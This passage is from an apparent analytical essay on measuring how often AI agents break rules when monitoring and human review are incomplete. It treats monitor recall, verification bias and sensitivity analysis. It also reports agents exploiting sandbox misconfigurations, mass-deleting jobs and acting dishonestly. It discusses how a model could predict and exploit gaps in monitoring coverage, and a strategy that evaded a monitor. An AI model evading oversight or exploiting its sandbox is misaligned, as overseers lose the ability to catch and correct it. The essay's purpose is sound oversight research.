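All of these methods require every kind of action to have some chance of review, a condition called positivity that Choe and colleagues also rely on. An action with no chance of review would need a weight of one divided by zero.

Software may not report an error when this condition fails, because the sum includes only reviewed actions. If the earlier example had a third stratum of a million actions that no monitor ever reads, dividing the 11,000 estimated violations by all three million actions would give 0.37%, which counts the whole third stratum as compliant. A common variant, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N, would give 0.55% again, which is correct only if the third stratum has the same violation rate as the other two combined. Without assumptions about the third stratum, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.37% to 33.7%.

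An outcome model will produce a prediction for the third stratum, but only by extrapolating from other kinds of action. The doubly robust correction can't fix a bad extrapolation, since it needs at least a few verdicts from that stratum to compare with the predictions. Landesberg and Narayan saw such a model fail when they used one to predict a more expensive judge's scores from a cheap AI judge's scores. The predictions were good for most of the AI systems they tried, but much too high for one deliberately unhelpful system. They discovered the error by getting some of the more expensive judge's scores for that system as well.

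Even a 0.2% sample of the third stratum would replace the range of 33 percentage points with an ordinary confidence interval.

### An unrecorded reason for skipping

Correction also fails when reviewers skip actions for a reason that is related to violations but isn't recorded in the log. Suppose half of the 4,000 administrator actions are ambiguous, and that 18% of the ambiguous actions and 2% of the clear ones are violations. Reviewers judge 10% of the ambiguous actions and 50% of the clear ones. The overall review rate is still 30% and there are still 400 violations, but reviewers now find only 56.

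An analyst who doesn't know about the ambiguity divides 56 by 0.3 and estimates 187 violations. Adding the 60 among ordinary actions gives an overall rate of 2.5%, while the true rate is 4.6%. The reviewed-only rate is now 1.7%, so the correction removes less than a third of the error. A doubly robust estimator needs only one of its two models to be correct, but it gives the same wrong answer here because both models lack the same feature.

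If reviewers marked each action as clear or ambiguous before deciding whether to judge it, the analyst could divide the violations found in each group by that group's review rate (36 by 0.1 and 20 by 0.5) and recover all 400. Adding one field to the log can therefore help more than using a better statistical model.

### Extreme weights

Some actions are so unlikely to be reviewed that a few verdicts dominate the result. At a review rate of 0.02%, one more violation in the sample adds 5,000 to the estimated total. Small chances are also hard to estimate. Mistaking a 1% chance for 2% halves a verdict's weight, while mistaking 50% for 51% hardly changes it.

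Analysts often cap the largest weights, which reduces chance error but adds bias. With a cap of 100 in the two-stratum example, the 20 violations in the second stratum count as 2,000 instead of 10,000. The estimated violation rate falls to 0.15%, with a narrow confidence interval (about 0.11% to 0.19%) that is far from the correct rate.

A common check for extreme weights is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 252,000 verdicts, it is about 7,900. This overstates the precision of the estimate, which is only as precise as one from a random sample of 4,400, because the formula doesn't account for the heavily weighted stratum also having most of the violations.

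Landesberg and Narayan encountered a more serious version of this. They had logs of one AI system's answers to 4,961 prompts and wanted to know how well other systems would score, so they gave more weight to answers the other systems were more likely to produce. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the actual sample to over 80%. But the weighted estimates still identified the better of two systems only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing would. For most comparisons, the logs contained too few answers of the kind the other systems typically gave.

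They derived a minimum for the standard error of any such weighted estimate:

standard error ≥ σ × a / √(b × n).

The standard error of the weighted compliance rate cannot be lower than aσ/√(bn) for any group of actions, where a is the group's share of all actions, b is its share of verdicts, n is the total number of verdicts, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome within the group. In the second stratum, a is 0.5, bn is 2,000 and σ is about 0.0995, so the minimum is 0.11 percentage points. This is almost the entire standard error of the weighted rate, and more verdicts from the first stratum would not lower the minimum.

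A doubly robust estimator does not fix thin coverage either. In Landesberg and Narayan's tests, it ranked pairs correctly 94.1% of the time, compared with 94.4% for their simpler method, which collected new answers from each system and scored them with the corrected judge. They had expected the doubly robust estimator to do better, but its weighted part mostly added noise.

### Anthropic's fixed-recall assumption

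Anthropic suggested in April that its coverage gaps probably resemble a fixed reduction in the monitor's recall, which is an informal correction of this kind. If so, missing coverage is easy to correct for. For example, if a monitor covers 80% of traffic and catches 90% of the violations in it, overall recall is 72%, and dividing the number of violations found by 0.72 gives the true number on average.

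This calculation assumes that a violation is as likely as any other action to fall within the monitored traffic. If only half of violations do, the monitor finds 45 of every 100, and dividing by 0.72 gives an estimate of about 63. "Fixed" could also mean only that the share of violations outside monitoring stays the same over time, even if it differs from the share of traffic outside monitoring. Month-to-month comparisons would then be sound, but nobody could calculate the level of violations without knowing that share.

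Anthropic wanted to catch a dangerous model rather than estimate a compliance rate, so it matters whether the monitor has an independent chance of detecting each attempt. If it does, a monitor with 72% recall would have a 98% chance of catching at least one of three attempts. If the model made all three in the same unmonitored setting, the chance would be zero.

The company expects a model that attempted something harmful to do so more than once. It argues that if each decision to act is roughly independent, even a model that acts at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attempt will probably make either none or at least two. This is correct, since with many opportunities the chances are about 37% for no attempts, 37% for one and 26% for two or more. But among the cases with any attempt, 58% have only one. That share is even higher at lower rates of action, so the argument that there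 will be repeated chances of detection is strong only if a misbehaving model acts fairly often.

Anthropic did not expect exploitation, because Mythos Preview did not name the real weaknesses when asked, and neither did earlier models or a version of Mythos Preview that refuses fewer requests. But it acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the missing coverage. It also acknowledges that its defences partly depend on secrecy and would work less well if someone had planted detailed instructions in a model's training data.

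However, a model that planned to exploit a weakness might not name it, and the models' answers are not evidence about accidental violations. The assumption therefore has much less support for a compliance rate, which also counts accidents, than for Anthropic's purpose.

The most direct test would be to judge random samples of traffic from inside and outside the monitored population and compare their violation rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, each sample would need about 23,500 transcripts. A difference would refute the simple version of the assumption, but it could arise either because agents exploit the lack of monitoring or because they do riskier work where they aren't monitored. Giving agents identical tasks in both settings, while secretly recording everything, would separate the two explanations.

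Violations that come to light in other ways offer an easier check. If monitoring covers 80% of traffic, about 80% of the violations that staff discover through code review or visible damage should also be in that traffic. Anthropic has described three mass deletions of computing jobs by its agents, two in monitored traffic and one outside it, but so few cases are compatible with almost any share.

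Anthropic may already hold better evidence. In August it ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations, and it reports that models had exploited various misconfigurations in their sandboxes, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. It doesn't say how many cases it found or how many transcripts it searched, so outsiders can't compare the rate with that in monitored traffic. Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring that month, which allows another comparison. If the newly monitored traffic has the same violation rate as the traffic already monitored, the fixed-recall assumption was reasonable for that traffic. If the rate is several times higher, the earlier counts were too low.

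## When people check only what the monitor flags

A monitor that reads all of a company's traffic gives every action a machine verdict, but people usually check only the actions it flags. If the monitor passes a violation, nobody finds out. This is a second layer of missing data, because human verdicts are needed to measure how good the machine verdicts are, but they exist only for flagged actions.

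Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, 880 of which are violations. The monitor flags 1,200 actions, and reviewers confirm 704 as violations and dismiss 496 as false alarms. The monitor misses the other 176 violations. The company reports 704 violations, a compliance rate of 99.3%, and can't tell from its records whether the monitor missed 176 violations, none or 10,000.

ai.rud.is describes a real check of this kind. After the eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers on contractors' traffic, Anthropic ran another classifier over the transcripts it had kept, looking for biological misuse. Apart from deliberate tests, that classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. How reassuring this is depends on the classifier's recall. If there had been three unrelated cases of misuse, a classifier with 80% recall would have had a 1% chance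 of missing all of them, and one with 20% recall a 51% chance.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Patients who test positive for a disease usually get a biopsy or another definitive exam, but those who test negative often don't. A study that counts only patients with a definitive result will include few of the people whose disease the test missed, so it will overestimate the share of cases the test catches. If only patients who test positive get the exam, every confirmed case is one the test caught, and its recall appears to be 100%.

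In *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983), Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this bias. They assume that, among patients with the same test result and recorded symptoms, those who had the definitive examination are representative of those who did not. An analyst can then apply the disease rate among examined patients with a given result to everyone with that result.

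In the example, the company might check all 1,200 flagged actions and a random tenth of the 98,800 that the monitor passed. Those 9,880 actions would include about 18 violations, which the correction multiplies by ten to estimate about 180 among all the passed actions. Specificity is the share of compliant actions that the monitor passes.

| | Checked actions only | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
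| Violations that the monitor flagged | 704 | 704 |
| Violations that it passed | 18 | 180 |
| Recall | 97.5% | 79.6% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 99.5% |

Without the correction, the monitor looks much better at catching violations than it is, and worse at leaving compliant actions alone.

The correction assumes a form of missingness at random, with the monitor's result as one of the recorded features. This assumption fails if people choose which passed actions to check for reasons connected with violations. For example, staff might check 100 passed actions because colleagues had complained about them, and find 50 violations. The corrected estimate would then count half of all 98,800 passed actions as violations. If reviewers instead avoided records that were hard to follow, the estimate would probably be too low. If nobody checks any passed actions, there is nothing to scale up, and the monitor's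 recall could be anywhere from 0.7% to 100%.

### Consequences that nobody sees

Some decisions prevent the outcome that would show whether they were right. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper of that title, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit a crime only if the judge releases the defendant. Released defendants are an unreliable guide to how similar defendants who were jailed would have behaved, because the judge may have reacted to something in the courtroom that isn't in the files.

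A monitor that blocks actions creates the same gap. If it stops an agent from deleting a folder, nobody learns whether anyone needed the files. A reviewer can still tell from the record whether the agent broke a rule against deleting without permission. But if the rule forbids causing data loss, the reviewer has to judge what would have happened had the deletion gone through. The agent may also give up or try another way after the block, so the rest of the log doesn't show what it would have done without a monitor.

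Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. If cases reach judges roughly at random, the most lenient judge releases many defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed, and researchers can see what happened to them. A company could similarly assign sessions at random to a stricter or a more lenient monitor, provided the lenient one still blocked anything seriously dangerous.

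Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone*, proposes a more direct remedy for companies that use an automated test score to decide whether to release a software change, drop it or try it on some users first. Only the trials measure how a change affects users, so if high scores stopped predicting real improvements among the automatically released changes, the trial results could look exactly as before. Schultzberg therefore recommends running trials on a random share of the changes that would otherwise be released automatically, and of the rejected ones if necessary.

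People can also check a random share of the actions the monitor passes. Blocked actions are harder to assess, because letting some of them run would risk the harm the block is meant to prevent. Running them in an isolated copy of the system would safely show some of their consequences.

### From a flag rate to a violation rate

If an analyst already knows how often a monitor errs, the flag rate alone is enough to estimate the violation rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for screening tests, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply it to AI judges. Write p for the flag rate, q₁ for recall, q₀ for specificity and θ for the true violation rate. Flags come from violations that the monitor catches and from false alarms on compliant actions, so

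p = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The result can depend heavily on specificity. For a monitor that flags 1.2% of 100,000 actions and catches 80% of violations, three nearly identical specificities give very different answers:

| Specificity | Real violations among the 1,200 flags | False alarms | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 704 | 496 | 0.88% |
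| 99.0% | 203 | 997 | 0.25% |
| 98.8% | 0 | 1,200 | 0% |

Because nearly all actions are compliant, a small change in how often the monitor wrongly flags them adds as many flags as a large change in violations. Recall matters much less. At 99.5% specificity, changing recall from 80% to 70% or 90% gives an estimated violation rate of 1.01% or 0.78%. If specificity were below 98.8%, the formula would give a negative rate, and the analyst would know that at least one input was wrong.

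People have to check many actions to measure specificity precisely enough to estimate the violation rate. Suppose they find 1,000 compliant actions and the monitor flags 5 of them. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 98.8% to 99.8%, so the violation rate could be from about 0.05% to 1.3%, even if recall is exactly 80%.

A company whose staff check every flag can avoid this difficulty. It knows that 704 flags are real, so it only has to divide by recall (704 / 0.8 = 880). But it can't learn the recall from checking flags.

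Comparing flag rates between agents is safe only if the monitor is equally accurate on both. The difference in flag rates is then the difference in violation rates multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, or about 0.8 in the example, so the better agent still looks better. Schultzberg points out that unequal accuracy can reverse the order. For example, a monitor might have 80% recall on both agents but a specificity of 99.5% on agent A and 99.0% on agent B. Flag rates of 1.2% for A and 1.4% for B would then correspond to violation rates of 0.88% and 0.51%, so B would be flagged more often despite committing fewer violations.

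Changing the monitor causes the same problem when rates are compared over time. Anthropic's fuller monitor flagged 0.3% of internal traffic early in Mythos Preview's deployment. After Anthropic switched to a version that reasons before it answers, the monitor flagged 1%. The agents may have behaved differently in the two periods, but the new version could account for the entire increase.

### Correcting machine verdicts with human ones

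Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require the analyst to estimate recall and specificity separately. People judge a random sample of actions that the monitor has also judged. The analyst works out how far the monitor's average is from the human average in that sample, and subtracts the difference from the monitor's average on the rest of the traffic:

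estimated violation rate = flag rate − average of (monitor's verdict − human verdict) in the sample,

where a verdict is 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. In the example, people might judge 5,000 random actions. The monitor flagged 60 of these, and people find 44 violations, including 9 that the monitor passed. It therefore has 16 too many, or 0.32% of the sample. Subtracting that from the flag rate of 1.2% gives 0.88%.

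Prediction-powered inference and the Rogan-Gladen formula are both accurate on average in large samples, but Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference has less chance error. It also did better in their simulations. One reason is that the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is less than 1 for any imperfect monitor, so the division magnifies chance errors in the flag rate and the error rates.

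They also examined a version that gives the monitor's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. For yes-or-no verdicts, with the best weight, no method can do better in large samples if people judge a simple random sample. Applying their formulas to the example gives the first four rows of this table:

| How the company uses 5,000 human verdicts | Standard error of the violation rate |
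|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the monitor | 0.13 points |
| Random sample with the Rogan-Gladen formula | 0.15 points |
| Random sample with prediction-powered inference | 0.12 points |
| Random sample with the weighted version | 0.10 points |
| All 1,200 flags and a random 3,800 passed actions | 0.07 points |

Here the Rogan-Gladen formula does worse than ignoring the monitor. With the weighted version, 5,000 human verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 9,000 would without the monitor. The method in the last row does better still, because staff check every flag and the only uncertainty is how many violations the monitor passed. As with any other stratum, the analyst must weight each of the 3,800 verdicts on passed actions by the number of actions it represents, which is 26. The sample would contain only about 7 missed violations, so the estimate would still be rough.

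The human sample has to include actions the monitor passed, because only those can contain violations it missed. Treating the 1,200 flagged actions as a random sample would give an impossible violation rate of about −40%. The monitor's average on them is 100% and the human average is 59%, so the method would subtract 41 points from a flag rate of 1.2%.

Random selection matters because the method assumes that the monitor's errors in the sample are typical of its errors elsewhere. Verdicts can be missing not at random, for example when reviewers abstain on the difficult actions in a sample. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that every version of the method they tested is then biased, and so is an estimate from the human verdicts alone.

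Like a poor outcome model, a poor monitor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. However, the company should not improve the monitor with the same human verdicts it uses for the correction. When Song and colleagues reused data this way in tests with satellite-based predictions of house prices, the confidence intervals were too narrow.

Both methods assume the human reviewer's verdict is correct. If a record doesn't show that an agent sent a file to the wrong person, the monitor and the reviewer will both mark the action as compliant, and no correction will recover the violation.

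In a related check described in Anthropic's April update, the company's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from areas such as reinforcement learning, where AI models score the agents' behavior. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that don't depend on the models' scores, and didn't find many important violations that the models had missed. This is some evidence that the scoring works, but to calculate recall, an outsider would need to know how many transcripts the researchers drew at random and how many violations those contained.

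### Tests with planted violations

Random samples are of little use for very rare violations. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity incidents left about 472 million that Claude never reviewed. If people had read a random 3,000 of those and found no incidents, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 0.1%, or about 470,000 incidents.

The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which puts its recall above about 40% with 95% confidence. But earlier scans had led Anthropic to all four, so they were probably easier for a scan to find than an unknown incident would be.

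To get more cases, companies write synthetic transcripts containing serious violations, or have people or AI models stage them, and count how many the monitor flags. The figures below are from Anthropic's April update. SHADE-Arena is a test in which an agent is supposed to pursue a hidden side task.

| Test cases | Monitor | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic single responses with misaligned reasoning | Response-only | 72% |
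| SHADE-Arena conversations | Response-only | 96–97% |
| SHADE-Arena side-task attempts | Fuller | 94–97% |
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | Fuller | 100% |
| Transcripts that people staged in an internal exercise | Fuller | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts of reckless or risky behavior | Fuller | 5 of 7 |

The fuller monitor's lowest figure in the table is for real transcripts, where it caught five of seven cases. Seven cases are too few to say how large the gap is, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 96%. But the two misses show that the monitor doesn't catch everything of this kind, although the synthetic transcripts alone might suggest that it does.

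The difference affects the compliance rate. If people confirm 704 violations and the company assumes 95% recall based on its synthetic tests, it will estimate about 740 violations in total. If recall on real violations is only 60%, the actual total is about 1,170.

Recall also varies with the kind of violation. A METR staff member looking for weaknesses found one strategy that the fuller monitor almost never flagged. An agent that broke a rule by accident would be unlikely to use that strategy, so this weakness matters more for catching a dangerous model than for measuring everyday compliance. But average recall over planted cases still depends on the mix of violations the testers chose, and nobody knows the mix in real traffic.

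Planted violations can't be used to measure specificity either. Anthropic's response-only monitor flagged 1.2% of internal traffic and 72% of the synthetic responses. If it also caught 72% of real violations, the violation rate in internal traffic could be anywhere from zero (if every flag was a false alarm) to 1.7% (if every flag was correct).

April's detection rates may also no longer apply. According to ai.rud.is, the fuller monitor used a newer Claude model by August.

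### What happens after the flag

GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, argues in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring from what the two companies publish. For example, Anthropic reports how many synthetic transcripts its monitors flag, but a later filter may discard a flag before a person reads it.

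Each stage of review can miss violations, and the losses compound. If a monitor flags 95% of violations, a filter keeps 80% of those and reviewers recognize 90% of what they read, people confirm only about 68% of all violations. GovAI therefore wants companies to report how many planted cases reach human reviewers and how many of those the reviewers escalate. It adds that these figures are informative only if the planted cases resemble real attacks.

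In Anthropic's small test of its second filter, 4 of 5 planted transcripts came through. Anthropic doesn't specify which version of the monitor it used, so it is hard to tell how many the filter itself discarded. The current monitor flags all five, so the filter would have discarded one. The earlier version flagged only four, so the filter might have discarded none. Anthropic also did not test the whole system on transcripts designed to evade it.

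Results on real cases are mixed. Anthropic reports that the full system surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions during Mythos Preview's deployment, along with some otherwise unnoticed dishonesty. But it failed to surface the two accidental mass deletions that the monitor had flagged. GovAI's criticism largely holds, because Anthropic has shown that its filter surfaces some serious cases but not what share of them.

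### Comparing the monitor with employee reports

OpenAI has compared its monitor's flags with violations that its staff noticed themselves. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that the monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. No real session triggered an alert at the highest severity level. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate-severity alert, and many of those were deliberate tests. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported.

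This comparison has the advantage of using real violations instead of synthetic ones. If employees noticed a random selection of violations, the share of their reports that the monitor also flagged would be a fair estimate of its recall. The estimate's precision would depend on the number of reports. If the monitor flagged 10 out of 10, recall could be as low as 69%. If it flagged 100 out of 100, recall would be at least 96%.

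GovAI objects that the result means little if employees catch only obvious misbehavior. Suppose 100 violations are obvious and 900 are subtle, and employees report 40 of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. A monitor that catches every obvious violation and 30% of the subtle ones will have flagged all 40 reported cases, but its recall across all 1,000 violations is only 37%. More reports of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without moving it closer to 37%.

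OpenAI's findings support part of the objection. Its monitor identified incidents that might otherwise have escaped notice, so employees were evidently not reporting everything. It is unknown whether the incidents they missed were also harder for the monitor to detect. A violation that damages an employee's files is obvious to that employee but could look ordinary in the transcript. Because employees and the monitor detect somewhat different things, the comparison is informative, but it can show only that the monitor catches the kinds of violation that people report.

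## Testing assumptions about the missing verdicts

Weighting and outcome models can't fully correct a compliance rate when reviewers skip risky-looking actions and the log doesn't record what made those actions look risky. The analyst then has to assume how much riskier the unreviewed actions are. A sensitivity analysis recomputes the compliance rate under a range of these assumptions to see whether any believable one would change the conclusion.

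### The missingness odds ratio

A pattern-mixture model gives reviewed and unreviewed actions separate violation rates. The log supplies the rate for reviewed actions, and the analyst assumes the other. Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, express the assumption as a single number, the informative missingness odds ratio. For agents, this is the odds of violation among unreviewed actions divided by the odds among reviewed ones, where odds means violations per compliant action. If v is the violation rate among reviewed actions and δ is the ratio, the rate among unreviewed actions is

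u = δ × v / (1 − v + δ × v).

At the hypothetical company with 10,000 actions, reviewers found 90 violations and 8,910 compliant actions, so the odds of a violation are 1 to 99. If the ratio is 10, the odds among the 1,000 unreviewed actions are 10 to 99, which is a violation rate of 10 in 109, or 9.2%.

| Odds ratio | Violation rate among unreviewed actions | Violations among the 1,000 | Compliance over all actions | Share of all violations that went unreviewed |
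|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10 | 99.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 48 | 98.6% | 35% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 92 | 98.2% | 50% |
| 30 | 23.3% | 233 | 96.8% | 72% |

A ratio of 1 means reviewed and unreviewed actions are equally risky. Ratios of zero and infinity give the worst-case bounds of 99.1% and 89.1%, respectively. Higgins and colleagues prefer odds to rates because no odds ratio can produce an impossible result, whereas multiplying a 1% violation rate by 150 would give 150%.

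The last column gives another way to judge whether a ratio is believable. An odds ratio is symmetrical, so a ratio of 10 also means that the odds of going unreviewed are ten times as high for a violation as for a compliant action. Readers who find odds unintuitive can ask instead whether reviewers could plausibly have missed half of all violations.

Higgins and colleagues warn against treating the assumed outcomes as if they were data. A company that reviewed half of its AI agents' actions and filled in the rest at the same violation rate would shrink its standard error by 29% without any new evidence.

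### The tipping point

It is often useful to calculate how large the ratio must be to change the conclusion. Suppose a customer requires 98% compliance. The company then fails if there are more than 200 violations in total, or more than 110 among the unreviewed actions. A violation rate of 11% gives odds of 0.11/0.89, or 0.124, which is 12.2 times the odds of 1/99 among reviewed actions. Compliance therefore falls below 98% once the ratio passes about 12. At that point, 55% of all violations would have gone unreviewed, compared with 9% of compliant actions.

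*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2026) recommends such tipping-point analyses for researchers who struggle to choose specific values for their assumptions. They only need to judge whether a ratio of 12 is believable, rather than commit to one such as 5 or 10.

Allowing for chance error moves the tipping point closer. If the company wants to describe how its agents behave in general, rather than in one month, the 95% confidence interval for compliance already includes 98% at a ratio of about 8. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* shows the same effect in a simulated treatment study. The estimated benefit disappears if missing patients did 7.2 points worse than predicted, but its confidence interval already includes zero if they did 4.7 points worse.

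Comparing two agents requires a ratio for each. Suppose another agent also has 9,000 verdicts and 1,000 unreviewed actions, but 135 violations, for a reported compliance rate of 98.5%. If the same ratio applies to both agents, the 99.0% agent stays ahead however large the ratio is. If the ratio is 5 for the 99.0% agent and 1/5 for the other, both have a compliance rate of 98.6%. The ranking depends much more on whether reviewers treated the two agents alike than on how selective they were overall.

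This test changes some medical results much more than others. Higgins and colleagues combined 17 trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia, and found that patients who took it were 1.57 times as likely to improve as those on a placebo. When they tried every combination of ratios of 2 and ½ in the two groups, the figure stayed between 1.41 and 1.76, and its confidence interval never included 1. A recent review of fertility treatment, *Ovulation triggers in unassisted reproduction, an old question still unanswered*, used the same ratios. Its main estimate showed no clear effect on pregnancy, but a ratio of 2 in the treated group and ½ in the other produced a clear benefit.

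### Choosing a plausible range

The medical convention of using ratios of 2 and ½ is probably too narrow for agents. Higgins and colleagues also plot ratios up to 5 and leave the choice to experts in the field. A ratio of 2 would lower the company's compliance rate only from 99.0% to 98.9%. Patients who drop out of a trial may differ only modestly from those who stay, but a reviewer who avoids ambiguous actions could be avoiding most of the violations. If 30% of the unreviewed actions were violations, the ratio would be 42.

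Knowing why verdicts are missing can narrow the range of compliance estimates. In the haloperidol trials, Higgins and colleagues counted patients who left for lack of benefit as not improved, and assumed that patients lost to follow-up resembled the rest of their group. An auditor could similarly allow ratios from 1 to 2 for timeouts and from 5 to 30 for abstentions. If timeouts and abstentions each account for half of the 1,000 missing verdicts, compliance is between 97.8% and 98.8%. Applying ratios from 1 to 30 to all the missing verdicts would give 96.8% to 99.0%.

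Even reasons for missing verdicts that seem harmless need checking. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI dental hygiene coach, found that missing scores clustered in particular judges and metrics and, for one judge, in longer prompts. The judges ran without random variation, so rerunning the local ones on the missing items produced the same failures. An auditor who assigns unreadable outputs a ratio of 1 should first check whether those outputs come disproportionately from long sessions.

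A range for one judge may not suit another. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one AI judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that physicians abstained more on harder questions, but the two AI judges that agreed with them most never abstained. A company that replaces human reviewers with an AI judge therefore can't assume that the old ratio still applies.

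The best basis for a range is a past follow-up in which the company judged some of its unreviewed actions. Without one, an auditor can compare the reviewed actions that were easy to judge with those that were hard. Suppose reviewers judged 8,000 actions on first reading and found 40 violations, but needed a senior colleague's help with another 1,000 and found 50 violations among them. The hard cases have a 5% violation rate, and their odds of violation are 5.2 times those of all reviewed actions. If the unreviewed actions resemble the hard cases, compliance is 98.6%, and 5.2 seems fairly far below the tipping point of 12.

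But the unreviewed actions could be harder than the hard cases. The odds of a violation are about 10.5 times as high among hard cases as among easy ones. If the odds rise by the same factor again from hard cases to unreviewed actions, 36% of the unreviewed actions are violations and compliance is 95.5%. The data support both calculations equally, so the gap between easy and hard cases makes some ratios plausible but can't be used to measure the ratio.

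Jackson, White and Leese (2010), in *How much can we learn about missing data?*, tried this approach in a trial of 409 people with schizophrenia. They measured how hard it was to get an interview by counting how many researchers had to arrange before completing one, and concluded that the missing scores were unlikely to depart far from missing at random. They also tried carers' reports of the patients' quality of life, but these were too weakly related to the patients' own answers to help. An auditor who asks an agent's user whether an unreviewed action was acceptable could likewise find that the answers are too weakly related to the missing verdicts.

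Experts can also help estimate the odds ratio without having to think in odds. Mavridis and White (2019), in *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis*, suggest asking them how many of the missing people had the outcome and calculating the ratio from the answer. If a security engineer guesses that 50 of the 1,000 unreviewed actions are violations, the ratio is (50/950)/(90/8,910), or 5.2. Mavridis and White advise asking for a range of plausible values as well as a best guess.

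Experts can be uncertain or confused. Those in the schizophrenia trial expected missing patients in the treatment group to score 2.9 points lower on average, but with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so they also thought it quite possible that missing patients scored higher. Jackson and colleagues also asked whether a large gap in one group would imply a large gap in the other. The six sets of answers ranged from no relationship to a perfect one, which is the disagreement that matters most for comparing two agents.

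Mason, Grieve and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for extending trial design to facilitate missing data sensitivity analyses*, asked 113 experts about missing results in a trial of psychological support in intensive care and received 59 usable questionnaires. Of the 29 usable ones about symptoms of post-traumatic stress, only 15 met their standard for high confidence. A company that asks three of its own engineers for an estimate about the missing verdicts should expect a rough answer, which may also be biased in the company's favor.

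### Heckman's selection model

Analysts can use a selection model to estimate the effect of selective review instead of assuming it. The economist James Heckman published the best-known version in 1979. Such a model needs a factor that changes the chance of review but not the chance of violation, and reviewers' workload is a natural candidate.

Suppose quiet and busy days bring the same kind of work. On quiet days reviewers judge 9,500 of every 10,000 actions and find 138 violations. On busy days they judge 8,000 and find 68. The violation rate among reviewed actions falls from 1.45% to 0.85%. The agents' behaviour can't explain the fall, so reviewers who are short of time must be skipping a larger share of violations than of compliant actions.

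For a yes-or-no outcome, the model gives each action two hidden scores. Reviewers judge the action if its reviewability score is above a threshold, which rises on busy days. The action is a violation if its risk score is above a fixed threshold. Heckman's key assumption is that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve), so one correlation describes how they are related. A correlation of about −0.5 and a true violation rate of 2% reproduce the figures for both kinds of day, so the estimated compliance rate is 98.0%.

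For outcomes on a numerical scale, the analyst first estimates each action's chance of review, then adds a term called the inverse Mills ratio to the regression for the outcome. This ratio is larger for reviewed actions that had little chance of review, and its coefficient shows how strongly selection distorts the outcomes.

The 98.0% compliance estimate depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. Without that assumption, the quiet days show only that between 1.4% and 6.4% of actions are violations, so compliance is between 93.6% and 98.6%. The busy days give a wider range that doesn't narrow these bounds. Nobody has observed the distribution's shape, and the estimate could be well off if violations fall into a few distinct kinds instead of along a smooth scale.

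Workload also fails as a factor if it is related to violations. For example, reviewers may be busiest just before a product launch, when agents do riskier work. The extra violations would then partly offset the fall in the detected rate on busy days, and the model would underestimate both the reviewers' selectivity and the number of violations. A heavy workload may also tire reviewers and lead to more mistakes, which would change the verdicts themselves.

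A company can avoid the first problem by randomly assigning sessions to reviewers with long or short queues. With an AI judge, it could randomly vary the wording of the instructions, since *JudgeSense* reports that rewording can change whether a judge answers. But wording can also change which verdict the judge gives, so the company would need to check the answers against human verdicts.

### AI measurements as shadow variables

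A shadow variable is close to the reverse of workload. It depends on whether an action is a violation, but has no further connection with whether the action was reviewed. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* uses a language model's readings of all the records, reviewed or not, as a shadow variable. The formal condition is

F ⊥ R | Y, X,

which means that among actions with the same true status Y and recorded features X, the measurement F is unrelated to whether a verdict exists (R). The paper calls the measurement "weak" because it may carry too little information to pin down a single answer, in which case it only narrows the bounds.

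For violations, the condition means that the AI reader must have the same recall and specificity on unreviewed actions as on reviewed ones. Suppose it flags 80% of the 90 violations that reviewers found, 1% of the reviewed actions that were compliant, and 90 of the 1,000 unreviewed actions. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives a violation rate of (0.09 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.99 + 0.80 − 1), or 10.1%, for the unreviewed actions. Adding those 101 violations to the 90 that reviewers found gives a compliance rate of 98.1%, apart from chance error. Because the outcome is yes or no, a simple flag is enough to reduce the bounds to one number.

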